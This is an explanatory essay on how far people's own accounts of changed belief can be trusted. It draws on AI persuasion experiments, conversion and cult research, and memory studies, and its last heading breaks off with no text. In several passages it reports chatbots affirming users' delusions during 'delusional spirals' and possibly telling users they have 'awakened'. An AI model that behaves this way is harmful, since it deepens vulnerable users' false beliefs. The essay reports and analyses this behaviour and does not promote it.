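# How reliable are people's own accounts of how an AI system changed their beliefs?

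## What is a person claiming when they say an AI system changed their mind?

People who use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes say that the conversations changed what they believe. Some credit a chatbot with talking them out of a conspiracy theory. Others blame one for drawing them into a delusion, or say they have come to depend on it. These statements are self-reports, which are what people say about their own beliefs, feelings, chatbot use or history in a survey, an interview or a public statement. Psychologists, pollsters and sociologists of religion studied self-reports of changed belief long before chatbots existed, and their findings help show what an account of AI influence can prove.

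Someone who says, for example, "ChatGPT convinced me the moon landing was real" is making five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What the speaker means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Past belief | "I used to think the landing was fake." | A record from that time, such as a survey answer or a message to a friend |
| Present belief | "I think it was real." | The speaker's answer today |
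| Difference | "My view has changed." | A past and a present answer to the same question |
| Cause | "ChatGPT changed it." | A comparison with similar people who did not use ChatGPT |
| Feature | "Its arguments did it." | A comparison with a chatbot that lacks the feature |

Only the speaker's claim about her current belief concerns the present, and the obvious way to find out what she believes now is to ask her. She has to rely on memory for what she believed before, unless somebody kept a baseline, meaning a record of what she thought before the influence began. Her claim that the two beliefs differ can be no more secure than her claim about the past one.

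Even with a baseline, a change in belief is hard to establish, because the before and after answers have to be about the same thing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) faced this problem in *Just the Facts*, which reports experiments on US adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and an AI model condensed the description into one statement. Participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which an AI argued against it. The statement often included a participant's own evidence, so a lower rating might have meant that the participant had rejected the evidence but kept the theory. To check this, the researchers had the model leave the evidence out for some participants. Ratings fell by 13.3 points in that group and by 10.9 points with the standard wording, so it is unlikely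 that participants had rejected only the evidence.

A single verb can imply which feature of the AI changed someone's mind, so this part of the claim is easy to miss. "Convinced" suggests that ChatGPT's arguments changed the person's mind, rather than its patience or air of authority. To test that, a researcher has to remove the arguments and see whether beliefs still change, as Costello and his colleagues did. The speaker cannot run this test on herself, and she may also have misunderstood the AI's position. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a noticeable gap between the position an AI response took and the position participants thought it took. If the speaker misunderstood what the AI was arguing, she is poorly placed to say which part of the argument changed her mind.

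### The effect of an AI system on one person

The claim about cause needs an exact definition. For one person, the effect of using an AI system is:

**the belief she holds after using it − the belief she would hold at the same moment had she not used it**

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives a general definition of a treatment's effect on a person as Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), where u is the person, t the treatment, c the alternative to it, and Y the outcome that the researcher measures. The second term, Y(u, c), is the counterfactual.

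What a person believed before using an AI system (the baseline) can be far from what they would believe now without it (the counterfactual), so the change in their belief may not be the system's effect. Suppose a woman rated "Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969" at 20 out of 100 in January, talked to ChatGPT in February, and rated the statement at 85 in March. Her measured change is 65 points. If she also watched a documentary that would have brought her to 60 by itself, the effect of ChatGPT is 25 points. The measured change can also be smaller than the effect. If a man rates a false belief at 85 in both months, his measured change is zero. But if his confidence would have fallen to 40 without a chatbot that kept agreeing with him, the chatbot had an effect of 45 points.

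When the speaker says that ChatGPT changed her mind, she is estimating ChatGPT's effect. She used it in February, so nobody can observe what she would have thought in March if she had not. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and illustrated it with a schoolchild who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and so cannot spend the same year on the standard one. The speaker knows more than other people about what she thinks now, but she cannot observe what she would have thought without ChatGPT either.

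People can sometimes estimate very accurately what would have happened otherwise. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) give the example of a skydiver who survives a fall with a parachute. No one saw the fall without the parachute, but everyone knows how it would have ended. They think attitudes are harder, partly because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. Opinions are also less predictable than falls. For example, people who think the moon landing was faked sometimes change their minds on their own.

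Researchers usually get around this problem by estimating an average effect instead of the effect on each individual. They randomly assign some people to receive the influence and others to a control group, then use the control group's average to estimate what the first group would have believed without the influence. In their second experiment, Costello and his colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 among people who discussed it with the AI, and by only 1.4 points in the control group. This is strong evidence of an average effect of about 13 points.

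The experiment cannot identify which people changed their minds because of the AI. Of the 324 people in the treated group who began above the midpoint of the scale, 75 (23%) ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. At the control group's rate, about five of the 75 would have crossed the midpoint anyway, though this estimate is rough because only three people in the control group crossed. All 75 could say "the AI changed my mind" with equal confidence, and those five or so would be wrong.

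Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative, which everyday statements leave out. Without ChatGPT, the speaker might have read nothing about the moon landing, or she might have read an encyclopedia. The choice of alternative matters a lot in the same experiment. One group received a single AI-written message about their theory instead of a conversation, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. The conversation had an effect of about 13 points relative to a chat about cats. Relative to the single message, its effect was about 3 points, which the researchers could not clearly distinguish from zero. For the average participant, then, the claim "the conversation changed my mind" is well supported if the alternative is a chat about cats, but doubtful if it is the single message.

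### Belief ratings, perceived change and causal stories

Writers on AI influence use the word "self-report" for answers to three very different questions.

A belief rating answers the question "What do you believe now?" The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes such ratings as the standard measure in persuasion studies, which generally record people's agreement with a statement before and after they read AI-generated text or talk with an AI system. Some studies use other measures, such as an experiment in which the researchers counted the errors that an AI led people to make. A typical example of the usual method is *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), in which participants moved a 0–100 slider before the conversation, straight after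 it, and again after the researchers had debriefed them. The researchers calculated the change from these ratings, so participants never had to say whether their beliefs had changed.

The question "How much have you changed?" asks for perceived change, so respondents have to remember their earlier view and work out the difference themselves. Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. One poll asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, had made them more or less likely to support him. Of the 575 voters, 29% answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock doubt that the allegations won Moore that much support. They think many of these voters were reporting how much they supported him, rather than how much their support had changed. Similarly, if a survey asks "Has ChatGPT made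 you more or less confident that vaccines are safe?", people who were confident all along may answer "more confident".

When people are asked what changed their mind, they answer with a story about causes. The sentence about the moon landing is an example, as are most newspaper interviews and legal complaints. Such a story usually contains a perceived change and adds a cause and often a feature.

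Most experiments on AI persuasion rely on belief ratings, so evidence that people misremember their old opinions or invent reasons for their choices doesn't automatically undermine these experiments. But when an experiment finds an average effect, that makes an individual's account of changing their mind more plausible without confirming it.

Belief ratings also have weaknesses. Participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, although Costello and his colleagues found no larger drop in ratings when they told people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. A more serious limit is that ratings may not predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and finds that their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour. In a second study,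 having the AI supply information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for shifting attitudes and the least effective for changing what people did. A higher rating is therefore good evidence of what people will say they believe, but weaker evidence that they will act on it.

### Sincerity, accuracy and two opposite errors

A self-report is sincere if the speaker believes it, and accurate if it is true. Listeners easily confuse the two. When someone tells a reporter about a humiliating delusion, hands over every message and gains nothing by it, there is good reason to trust their honesty, but this does not show that they would have avoided the delusion without the chatbot. The usual checks on a witness, such as looking for a motive to lie, test sincerity, so an honest person who is mistaken about their own past will pass them.

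In a review quoted by Graham and Coppock, the psychologists Briñol and Petty concluded that "people can err in either direction" about whether their minds changed. They can deny a change that happened, as when someone moves 15 points during a conversation and afterwards says they had always thought so. They can also report a change that did not happen, as when someone who never seriously doubted the moon landing remembers having been a sceptic. Religious converts can sincerely make this second mistake when they retell their past to fit their new faith, a habit that sociologists call biographical reconstruction.

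Some people exaggerate a change and others overlook one, so no single correction will fix both errors. A researcher who discounts every account by a fixed amount will treat people who overlooked a real change as if they had exaggerated one. In a large survey the errors may cancel out, leaving the share of people who report a change about right even though many individual answers are wrong. Collections of personal stories leave out people who changed without noticing, because only people who think something happened to them come forward.

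### Who relies on these accounts

Researchers often find participants through self-reports like these. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied the stored conversations of 19 people. (A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow and the chatbot affirms them; an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind a chatbot.) Some participants had identified themselves as psychologically harmed by chatbots, some came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and some were referred by journalists who had investigated the events in their logs. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests whether newer chatbots still behave in the ways associated with such spirals, uses transcripts from 18 users who reported having been through one. Both projects took their data from the transcripts rather than the self-reports.

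Clinicians need different information from a patient's account at different times. A psychiatrist deciding how ill a patient is mostly needs to know what the patient believes now and how firmly. The cause of the belief starts to matter when the patient asks whether to stop using the chatbot.

Regulators and courts cannot avoid the harder claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought complaints against OpenAI within a single week in October 2026. An official who wants to require a particular safeguard has to know which product feature causes the harm and how often, and one user's story can't establish either.

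Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes an earlier case in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions because it lacked safeguards. His complaint also says that he already had the delusions when he shared them with ChatGPT, so the dispute is about how his illness would have progressed with the safeguards in place. The families in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* face a further difficulty because, where the user has died, relatives have to describe what changed, and nobody can ask the user what they believe now.

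## Why do converts retell their past to fit the new belief?

Sociologists studying why people join new religions usually began by asking converts. But a convert looks back on her old life with beliefs she did not hold then, so she may describe a year as miserable even though she enjoyed it at the time. *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) describes this biographical reconstruction in detail, and later researchers have found it in many other groups.

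David Snow spent a year and a half inside Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement of Japanese origin whose members chanted to a sacred scroll, expected the chanting to improve every part of their lives, and recruited friends and strangers. He attended about three meetings a week, went on recruiting trips and gave a testimony when members called on him. Some of them did not know he was a researcher. He noticed that certain members talked very differently from the rest, and he and Richard Machalek used the difference to define a convert. By their definition, a person can join a movement or declare their faith in public without being a convert. Converts differ from other members in four habits of talk and reasoning.

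Converts tend to explain everything by a single cause, which Snow and Machalek call a master attribution scheme. A 20-year-old who used to blame parents, school and society for any trouble had learned through chanting that the real source was "myself". Converts also refuse to compare their faith with anything else (the "suspension of analogical reasoning"). When a recruit said the movement's recruiting was just like what Hare Krishna members did in the street, a convert of several years insisted that the two were not the same. Converts also carry their new role into every activity. One who hoped to become a nationally ranked tennis player had felt "like I was playing for world peace" at two recent tournaments.

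The remaining habit is biographical reconstruction, in which the convert decides that she misunderstood her old life and retells it according to her new belief. A 16-year-old member said that before she found the movement she had almost failed out of school and had thought only about weekends, her boyfriend and getting high with her friends. "I was really a bum," she said, and what she had taken for a cool way to live was "really very phony". Her school could confirm that she nearly failed, but no record could confirm that she was a bum, and by her own account she did not think so at the time.

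Snow and Machalek believed that the retelling sometimes went beyond such verdicts. Snow knew a number of converts well and thought their stories often contained exaggerations and inventions, though sincere ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper gives no case in which he compared a convert's story with a record of her earlier life. Their definition also settles part of the question in advance, because it counts people as converts only if they reinterpret their past. Snow's fieldwork does show that many committed members of one movement talked this way and described their former selves in very similar terms.

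### Where converts learn the story

Snow and Machalek took much of the idea from Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's 1960s book *The Social Construction of Reality*. Berger and Luckmann called a change of worldview "alternation" when it is so complete that the person seems to have switched worlds. The person then divides their life by the formula "then I thought ... now I know", and may even add events to the past "wherever they are needed to harmonize the remembered with the reinterpreted past". Berger and Luckmann did not regard this as lying, because the person is bringing the past into line with what they now believe is true. They also thought it was easier to have a conversion experience than to keep taking it seriously, which requires the company of people who share the belief.

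Those people also teach the convert how to tell the story. The sociologist James Beckford showed this in a 1978 study of Jehovah's Witnesses, summarised in McKinnon's *The sociology of conversion narratives*. The Witnesses' organisation, the Watchtower Society, teaches that people come to the truth through slow, careful study under its guidance. In the stories Beckford heard, the Society played the central role and the convert recognised the truth gradually, with few of the sudden revelations common in other converts' accounts. Telling the story in the approved way also showed other Witnesses that the speaker was a competent member.

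Some groups teach converts to tell a story of continuity, so converts' accounts can hide a change as well as exaggerate one. Many Muslims speak of "reverting" to Islam because they hold that everyone is born in submission to God. Neo-pagans whom the sociologist Erin Johnston studied said they had always been this way, although most had earlier been active in another religion.

Groups may tell different stories because people really do join them in different ways. A long course of Bible study, for example, may well produce gradual conversions. McKinnon thinks researchers who compare religions have been too quick to assume this, and first need to know what each group teaches its members to say. The accounts of Johnston's neo-pagans are easier to judge, because their earlier religious activity conflicts with their claim, taken literally, that nothing changed.

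### Can a convert's story explain the conversion?

Snow and Machalek saw that their argument cast doubt on most research into why people convert. Sociologists try to find the cause of a conversion from the convert's story, but converts tell that story from the viewpoint the conversion gave them, so the conversion partly shapes their account of what caused it. Snow and Machalek called this a "peculiar paradox" and regarded what converts say about their earlier lives and motives as suspect.

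The paradox mattered most for the theory of John Lofland and Rodney Stark, which the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* calls the most often cited model of conversion. In 1965, after studying early American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church, they proposed that a person converts fully only when seven conditions are all met. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu. They used Snow's observations, interviews with 15 core members, and a random sample of 504 testimonies published in the movement's newspaper between 1966 and 1974. The percentages below come from the 330 testimonies that contained the relevant details.

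| Condition in the model | What Snow and Phillips found |
|---|---|
| Acute and lasting tension | Members recalled about three problems each, but some said they had noticed none before joining |
| A religious approach to problems | 22% clearly had one before joining |
| Seeing oneself as a religious seeker | At most about 22% did |
| Meeting the group at a turning point | 72% mentioned an event such as a divorce or a lost job, but members usually placed their turning point after joining |
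| A bond with a member | Friends or relatives recruited 82% |
| Weak ties outside the group | Little support; joining sometimes strengthened these ties |
| Intensive contact with other converts | Strong support |

The troubles that converts to Nichiren Shoshu recalled were ordinary ones, and most people who had them never joined. In their testimonies, 69% of the 504 members recalled a "spiritual" problem such as having no purpose in life, and about half recalled trouble in their marriages, families or other relationships. Tension from such problems could explain why these members converted only if other people had fewer or milder problems. Snow and Phillips therefore looked at a 1957 University of Michigan survey of American adults, in which roughly 41% reported marital problems and 75% reported problems raising their children. The two sets of figures come from different questions, so we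 can't subtract one from the other.

Some members also said they discovered their problems only after joining. One man said he hadn't thought he had any until chanting solved them. Another called his old self "a total loser" but said that at the time "I thought I was pretty cool". Snow and Phillips suggest that conversion may have produced the problems by giving members new standards for judging their lives.

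That is a reasonable reading, but the testimonies are also consistent with converts coming to see their past more accurately. A man who drinks too much may sincerely think he is fine, stop drinking after he joins a religious group, and only then see how bad things were. So we can't tell which version to believe just because a convert has changed her story. Nor can we settle the matter from the testimonies, because members gave them after joining (half had belonged for about 14 months or more) for a newspaper that the movement used to attract recruits. Even "I thought I was pretty cool" is a memory, and it fits the way members of the religion speak of having been blind.

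Converts also changed which events they saw as turning points. In Lofland and Stark's model, a turning point comes when a job, a marriage or a course of study has ended and the person has to do something new, and they meet the group at that time. Nichiren Shoshu members often mentioned such events but seldom called them turning points. One nurse, who had been losing patience with her work and had already belonged to the movement for some time, said her turning point was its San Diego convention, where she found real faith. A sociologist who assumed that this turning point came before she joined would have mistaken a later event for a cause of her joining.

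McKinnon thinks the model nevertheless sounded convincing because it has the elements of a good story. He draws on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who argued that people make sense of their lives by arranging events into a plot, and that they can choose and order those events only once they know the ending. A plot has to start with something going wrong, its main character needs traits that make the outcome believable, and there is often a moment when everything becomes clear. In Lofland and Stark's model, McKinnon finds these elements in the convert's tension, religious seeking and turning point, and he suspects that Lofland and Stark mistook them for stages of conversion.

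An interviewer can unintentionally encourage this retelling. McKinnon points out that if a convert mentions no early interest in religion, the listener notices a gap in the story and asks about it. Most people can then remember something, such as a grandmother who prayed or a book that impressed them at 15. The same person might leave both out when applying for a job or filing for divorce, and choose other true events that lead to a different ending.

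McKinnon's argument shows that converts would mention tension, seeking and a turning point whether or not these helped cause their conversion, so they may still have been causes. The argument fits the results in the table fairly well. The conditions that a plot needs did poorly, while two that McKinnon does not trace to the plot, friendship with a member and intensive contact with the group, held up. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* likewise reports that the model's claims about what people were like before converting did worst in tests.

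### Comparing converts with people who did not convert

Even if converts remember their past accurately, their accounts alone cannot show whether troubled people are more likely to convert. Max Heirich investigated this question in 1977 by comparing Catholic Pentecostals, who reported an experience they called baptism in the Holy Spirit, with Catholics who had not joined the movement. Snow and Phillips quote his conclusion that stress, at least as he measured it, was "insufficient to account" for conversion. Earlier religious habits, such as attending Mass, did not account for it either. Heirich also thought that the converts exaggerated how sinful they had been, which made their conversions seem more powerful.

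Snow and Phillips also noticed that the Catholics in Heirich's study seemed less inclined than Nichiren Shoshu members to describe their earlier lives as stressful. They think this is more likely because each group's beliefs determined how much trouble its converts saw when they looked back than because the Buddhist movement attracted more troubled people.

Some comparisons had different results from Heirich's. Ullman (1979), in *Change of Mind or Heart*, found that converts reported a more stressful and traumatic childhood and a more stressful adolescence than non-converts. The converts' fathers were also absent unusually often. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) likewise found that people who had been through a religious change described different earlier experiences from people who had not, although converts hardly differed from the others who had changed.

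A comparison group shows how common a supposed cause is among people who did not convert, but it does not correct the converts' memories. Ullman's converts may have had harder childhoods, or they may have learned to see ordinary childhoods as hard. The finding about fathers is more persuasive than the one about stress, since a convert is unlikely to be mistaken about whether her father lived at home. These studies show why a researcher who interviews only converts cannot conclude that trouble led them to convert, but they give no reason to assume that the troubles are imaginary.

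### Do people who leave tell a different story?

Former members went through many of the same events as the people who stayed, but they describe them as people who left. Their accounts mattered a great deal in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, when an "anti-cult" movement of worried relatives, mental health professionals and lawyers argued that groups such as the Unification Church brainwashed their recruits. Anthony, a critic of the movement, explains that this claim supported a legal argument that the constitutional protection of religious freedom did not cover recruits' choice to join if they had not been thinking freely. Some families hired "deprogrammers", who tried to argue members out of their beliefs and sometimes held them by force.

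Much of the evidence for brainwashing came from people who had been through this process. Lewis (1986) therefore asked, in *Reconstructing the "Cult" Experience*, whether former members' attitudes depended on how they had left and whom they had met afterwards. In *Post-Involvement Attitudes*, a later summary of his research, he reports that negative attitudes matching the cult stereotype correlated highly with exposure to anti-cult ideas. He later collected more limited data from former members of two other groups, who generally thought well of the groups they had left.

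Trudy Solomon had reached a similar view in 1981, in a survey of people who had left the Unification Church. She suggested that the anti-cult movement became a reference group for them, meaning people whose attitudes and values they came to share. She thought this happened whether they had sought out the movement or deprogrammers had imposed it on them. On her account, ex-members learn to describe their time in the church much as new members of Nichiren Shoshu learn to describe their lives before it.

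For *Leaving Cults* (1987), Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God of their own accord, along with 45 who were still members. He reported an "almost complete absence of brainwashing accusations". *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* found that most of the 66 former members it studied remained notably loyal to the church and its beliefs, but that those who had been deprogrammed held more negative views. The deprogrammed former members had also gone on to coerce other members into leaving, which gave them another reason to believe that members could not leave freely.

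These studies agree that accounts of brainwashing come mostly from people who left a group after contact with deprogrammers or other critics. This doesn't show that the accounts are false, because people weren't randomly assigned to meet a deprogrammer. Families were probably more likely to hire one when a son or daughter seemed to be in serious trouble, and people with bad memories of a group had more reason to seek out its critics. In either case, a worse experience would explain both the contact and the account. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* compared 50 members and former members of various groups: people who had left after deprogramming, people who had left without it, people who had returned to the group, and members who feared being deprogrammed. They also differed in how long they had spent in the group and whether their parents were still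 married. Without accounts from before the deprogramming, a researcher cannot say how much of the difference in accounts the deprogrammers caused.

The way researchers found their subjects adds to the uncertainty. Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, observes that samples from organisations critical of cults contain more people who went through deprogramming or counselling. Deprogrammers had worked on 70% of the 426 former members in one survey, but only 13% of the 301 in another. Langone adds that studies that depend on a group's cooperation may miss its critics, and that the most distressed former members may be the hardest to find. One researcher looked for 60 former members of a psychotherapy group, the Center for Feeling Therapy, and could locate only 20. Wright found his leavers through posters and newspaper advertisements around universities, which were unlikely to reach anyone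 whose life had fallen apart.

Other evidence counts against the strongest version of the brainwashing claim, in which recruits have no control at all. Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church in Britain, remarks in *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* that people regularly left the church of their own free will. Beckford estimated that about three quarters of British recruits had left within a year. The church's methods were therefore not irresistible, though they may still have strongly affected some of those who stayed.

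### Which parts of a story hold up best?

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought his colleagues were too quick to discount former members' accounts. He argued in the 1990s that these were about as reliable as the accounts of people who had stayed. If he was right, a scholar who distrusts former members has just as much reason to distrust current ones, who have a faith to defend and friends who may hear what they say. McKinnon similarly holds that a former member's story is neither more nor less true than a believer's. Both groups could still be wrong about the same things, but if they are equally reliable, there is no basis for the common practice of believing whichever side one already favours.

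Zablocki also defended a narrower idea of brainwashing, using the word for the ways a group makes committed members feel unable to leave. He did not think it explained how they were recruited. CREST's *Twist how beliefs may come and go* also allows that members may come to feel this way, as their investments and sacrifices add up over the years and they have more to lose by leaving. The high turnover among new recruits is not evidence against this narrower idea, which concerns people who have already stayed a long time.

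Another reason not to dismiss these accounts entirely is that a listener can reject a former member's explanation and still take seriously the events she describes. "I was brainwashed" is a theory about causes, and she may well have learned it from somebody else. Its meaning has also shifted. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* describes how the theory once involved physical force, which its defenders later replaced with "psychological coercion". But if she also says that leaders read her letters and that she slept four hours a night for a month, other members could confirm or deny it.

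Research on converts suggests that people retell events like these more accurately than they judge what the events meant. Snow and Phillips could not tell from testimonies whether members had really been unhappy, but they could tell who had introduced the members to the movement. Friends or relatives had recruited 82% of those whose testimonies appeared in the newspaper. In the chanting group that Snow knew personally, 13 of the 15 most active members had come through someone they already knew. The two sources agree closely on how members were recruited, even though the newspaper printed testimonies to win recruits.

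Surveys of religion use the same distinction. Pew Research Center's *Vance is among 1.5% of Americans who have converted to Catholicism* (2026) explains that Pew asks people separately about their current religion and the one they grew up in. Anyone whose answers differ has switched. Respondents don't have to say how much they have changed or why, and a parent could often check the answer about childhood. Pew also collects reasons for converting, which can be undramatic. Axios' *Vance gives Catholic converts a bigger stage* (2026) reports that 49% of American converts to Catholicism mention a Catholic spouse or partner, or a wish to marry in the Church. That is still a self-report about a cause, but it is easy to check whether the convert had a Catholic partner at the time.

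Snow and Machalek believed that converts invented events as well as meanings. It is hard to tell from their work or McKinnon's how often this happens, because neither compared converts' stories with records made before the conversion. Balch came closer. He joined a UFO cult under cover in 1975 and spent seven weeks watching how it recruited and trained its members. He then interviewed 36 people who had dropped out. He could compare their memories of daily life in the group with his own observations, but he could not observe what they had believed before they joined.

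### How far do accounts of AI influence resemble conversion stories?

People who say that an AI system changed them also reinterpret their past to fit what they now believe. Suppose a man now thinks that a chatbot drew him into a delusion. When he looks back, he will find warning signs in conversations that seemed harmless at the time, and he may remember feeling uneasy about them even if he didn't. His story will probably include a low point that made him vulnerable and a moment when he saw the truth. Both may have happened, but listeners would expect such a story to include them whether or not they did.

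Such a man resembles first a convert and then an ex-member. During the delusional spiral he may have told friends that the chatbot had opened his eyes, and a few months later he tells them that it trapped him. An interviewer who meets him only afterwards hears the second account and can't compare it with the first. If he is suing the company, he also has a legal reason to stress the chatbot's role, as families had a legal reason to stress brainwashing.

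Heirich's method applies directly to AI users. If most people who describe a delusional spiral say they had been lonely or short of sleep, a researcher also needs to know how many equally heavy users were lonely or short of sleep and came to no harm, which interviews with harmed users alone cannot show.

However, some of the conditions that shaped converts' stories may be missing when an AI changes someone's beliefs. Nichiren Shoshu held discussion meetings four evenings a week, printed testimonies in its newspaper and gave each new member a guide, who answered questions and kept in constant touch. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory after one conversation with an AI, as some of Costello and his colleagues' participants did, has no congregation to teach her how to describe the change and no audience waiting to hear about it. Her account may be wrong for other reasons, but it is less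 likely to follow a script. Support groups and news coverage could provide a script for people who believe a chatbot harmed them. The chatbot could also provide one, if it tells a user that he has "awakened" and he then describes his earlier life as sleep.

The size of the change also affects how much people retell their past. Snow and Machalek kept the word "conversion" for a change in the whole framework through which a person interprets life, and contrasted it with a casual change of opinion. AI persuasion experiments mostly measure changes of opinion. Someone who comes to believe that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission has far more reason to rewrite his biography than someone who becomes somewhat more confident about the moon landing. But Snow and Machalek thought that everyone reinterprets the past to some extent, and laboratory studies of memory can show whether people do so even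 after small changes.

The clearest difference is that people who talk to a chatbot often leave a dated chat log, whereas Snow had to rely largely on what members told him about their lives before they joined. If a man remembers doubting the chatbot in January, someone can look for those doubts in his messages from that month, though he may have had doubts he never typed. The log also starts with his first message, so it contains a baseline only if he happened to write down his beliefs before the chatbot had influenced them.

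## Can people remember what they used to believe?

Sociologists could seldom check converts' memories, because hardly anyone had recorded what the converts believed before they joined. Psychologists avoid this problem by changing people's opinions themselves. They record what people think about an issue, shift their opinions with an essay, a discussion or an article, and then ask them to recall their original answers. They can then measure how far each recalled answer is from the recorded one.

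In an early experiment, published in 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own position on a university issue. Writing the essays moved the students' opinions towards what they had written. When the students tried to recall their earlier answers, what they reported was close to their new opinions. Bem thought that people often work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. If so, a student who has just written an essay infers their opinion from it and may have no separate memory of the old one.

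In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman used discussion instead of essays. According to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, they asked high-school students about several social issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing in small groups with others who shared their view. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued hard for the opposite side, and the students' opinions moved towards that person's. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reports that the students then recalled their first opinions as closer to their new ones than they really were.

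### How much of the change do people miss?

Wolfe and Williams measured the error in two experiments of their own. At the start of a semester, American psychology students rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"). The researchers invited back students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. Between 6 and 11 weeks later, 128 students in the first experiment and 117 in the second read an article of about 1,900 words on the research into spanking. The researchers randomly assigned each student an article that either agreed with the student's belief or opposed it. Afterwards the students rated their belief again, and then tried to recall their original rating.

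In the table below, a rating of 1 means the firmest belief in a student's original position, whichever side that was, and higher ratings mean weaker belief. Perceived change is the rating after reading minus the recalled rating.

| Experiment and article | Rating before | Rating after | Recalled rating | Measured change | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
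| First, agreeing | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Second, opposing | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Second, agreeing | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Students who read the opposing article changed their views by almost 1.8 points on average, but what they remembered of their earlier views implied a change of only 0.44, about a quarter of the actual amount.

The article probably caused only part of that movement. The researchers had picked students with extreme answers. Some of these students had probably answered more extremely than usual that day, so their next answers would tend to be milder whatever they read. Students who read an article supporting their own view also became slightly milder, which the article should not have caused. If we subtract their movement, the opposing article changed what students believed by about 1.4 points and what they remembered believing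 by about 0.9, so students noticed roughly a third of the article's effect.

Ordinary forgetting cannot explain these results by itself. Both groups had the same time to forget their first answer, yet an article they read that day changed what they remembered answering weeks before. Students also don't seem to have simply copied the number they had just written down. In later research, Wolfe, Williams and three colleagues varied whether people gave their current belief or their old one first, and the order did not affect either answer.

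Understanding the article better did not seem to help either. The researchers tested how well students recognised sentences from it and, in the second experiment, how much of its evidence they could list. Neither score predicted how accurately students recalled their old belief. Failing to find a link is weak evidence that none exists, but the results don't support the assumption that people who can explain an argument clearly also know how much it changed their beliefs.

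These averages could come from very different patterns of individual memory. Perhaps every student noticed a little of the change, or perhaps a minority remembered their first answer exactly while the rest assumed they had always thought as they did now. An interviewer listening to one person would want to know which happened, but can't tell from the averages.

### How people work out what they used to think

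The psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation in 1989 that covers both this error and the opposite one. On his account, people do not retrieve an old attitude from memory as they might look up an old letter. They infer it in three steps:

1. They start from what they think now, which is easy to find out.
2. They consider whether they are likely to have changed. Ross called people's assumptions about this "implicit theories", because people hold them without necessarily putting them into words.
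3. They infer the past from the first two steps. If they see no reason to have changed, they give their present view as their old one. If they do see a reason, they move their answer away from their present view.

Schwarz (2007), in *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports*, describes a patient who tries to say how much pain she was in last week. She starts from today's pain and adjusts the figure only if she can think of a reason why last week was different. When researchers compared chronic pain patients' memories of a week with the diaries they kept at the time, patients in a lot of pain on the day of the interview overestimated the week's pain, and those in little pain underestimated it. Schwarz thinks people assume too much stability in many areas of life. Their estimates of their past income, drinking and smoking also lean towards current levels.

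A small formula, which simplifies Ross's theory, makes its consequences easier to see:

**perceived change = w × measured change + (1 − w) × assumed change**

Here w measures how much the person's answer depends on real memory, from 0 to 1. If w is 1, she remembers her old belief perfectly. If w is 0, she infers it entirely, and her answer to "How much have you changed?" reflects only how much she assumes people like her change.

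Suppose a woman rated a conspiracy theory at 80 out of 100 before a series of conversations with a chatbot and rates it at 60 now. She thinks of her opinions as stable, so her assumed change is 0. If w is 0.25, her perceived change is a quarter of the actual 20-point drop, or 5 points, and she recalls her old rating as 65.

Suppose a man with an equally poor memory believes the conversations transformed him. He went from 65 to 60 but assumes he must have dropped by about 25 points. His perceived change is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 25, or 20 points, so he recalls starting at 80.

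| | True rating before | Rating now | Recalled rating | Measured change | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She assumes stability | 80 | 60 | 65 | 20 | 5 |
| He expects a transformation | 65 | 60 | 80 | 5 | 20 |

Her belief dropped four times as much as his after the chatbot conversations, but anyone who interviewed them both would conclude that his had dropped more. Both are sincere and correctly report what they believe today.

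### People who expect to have changed

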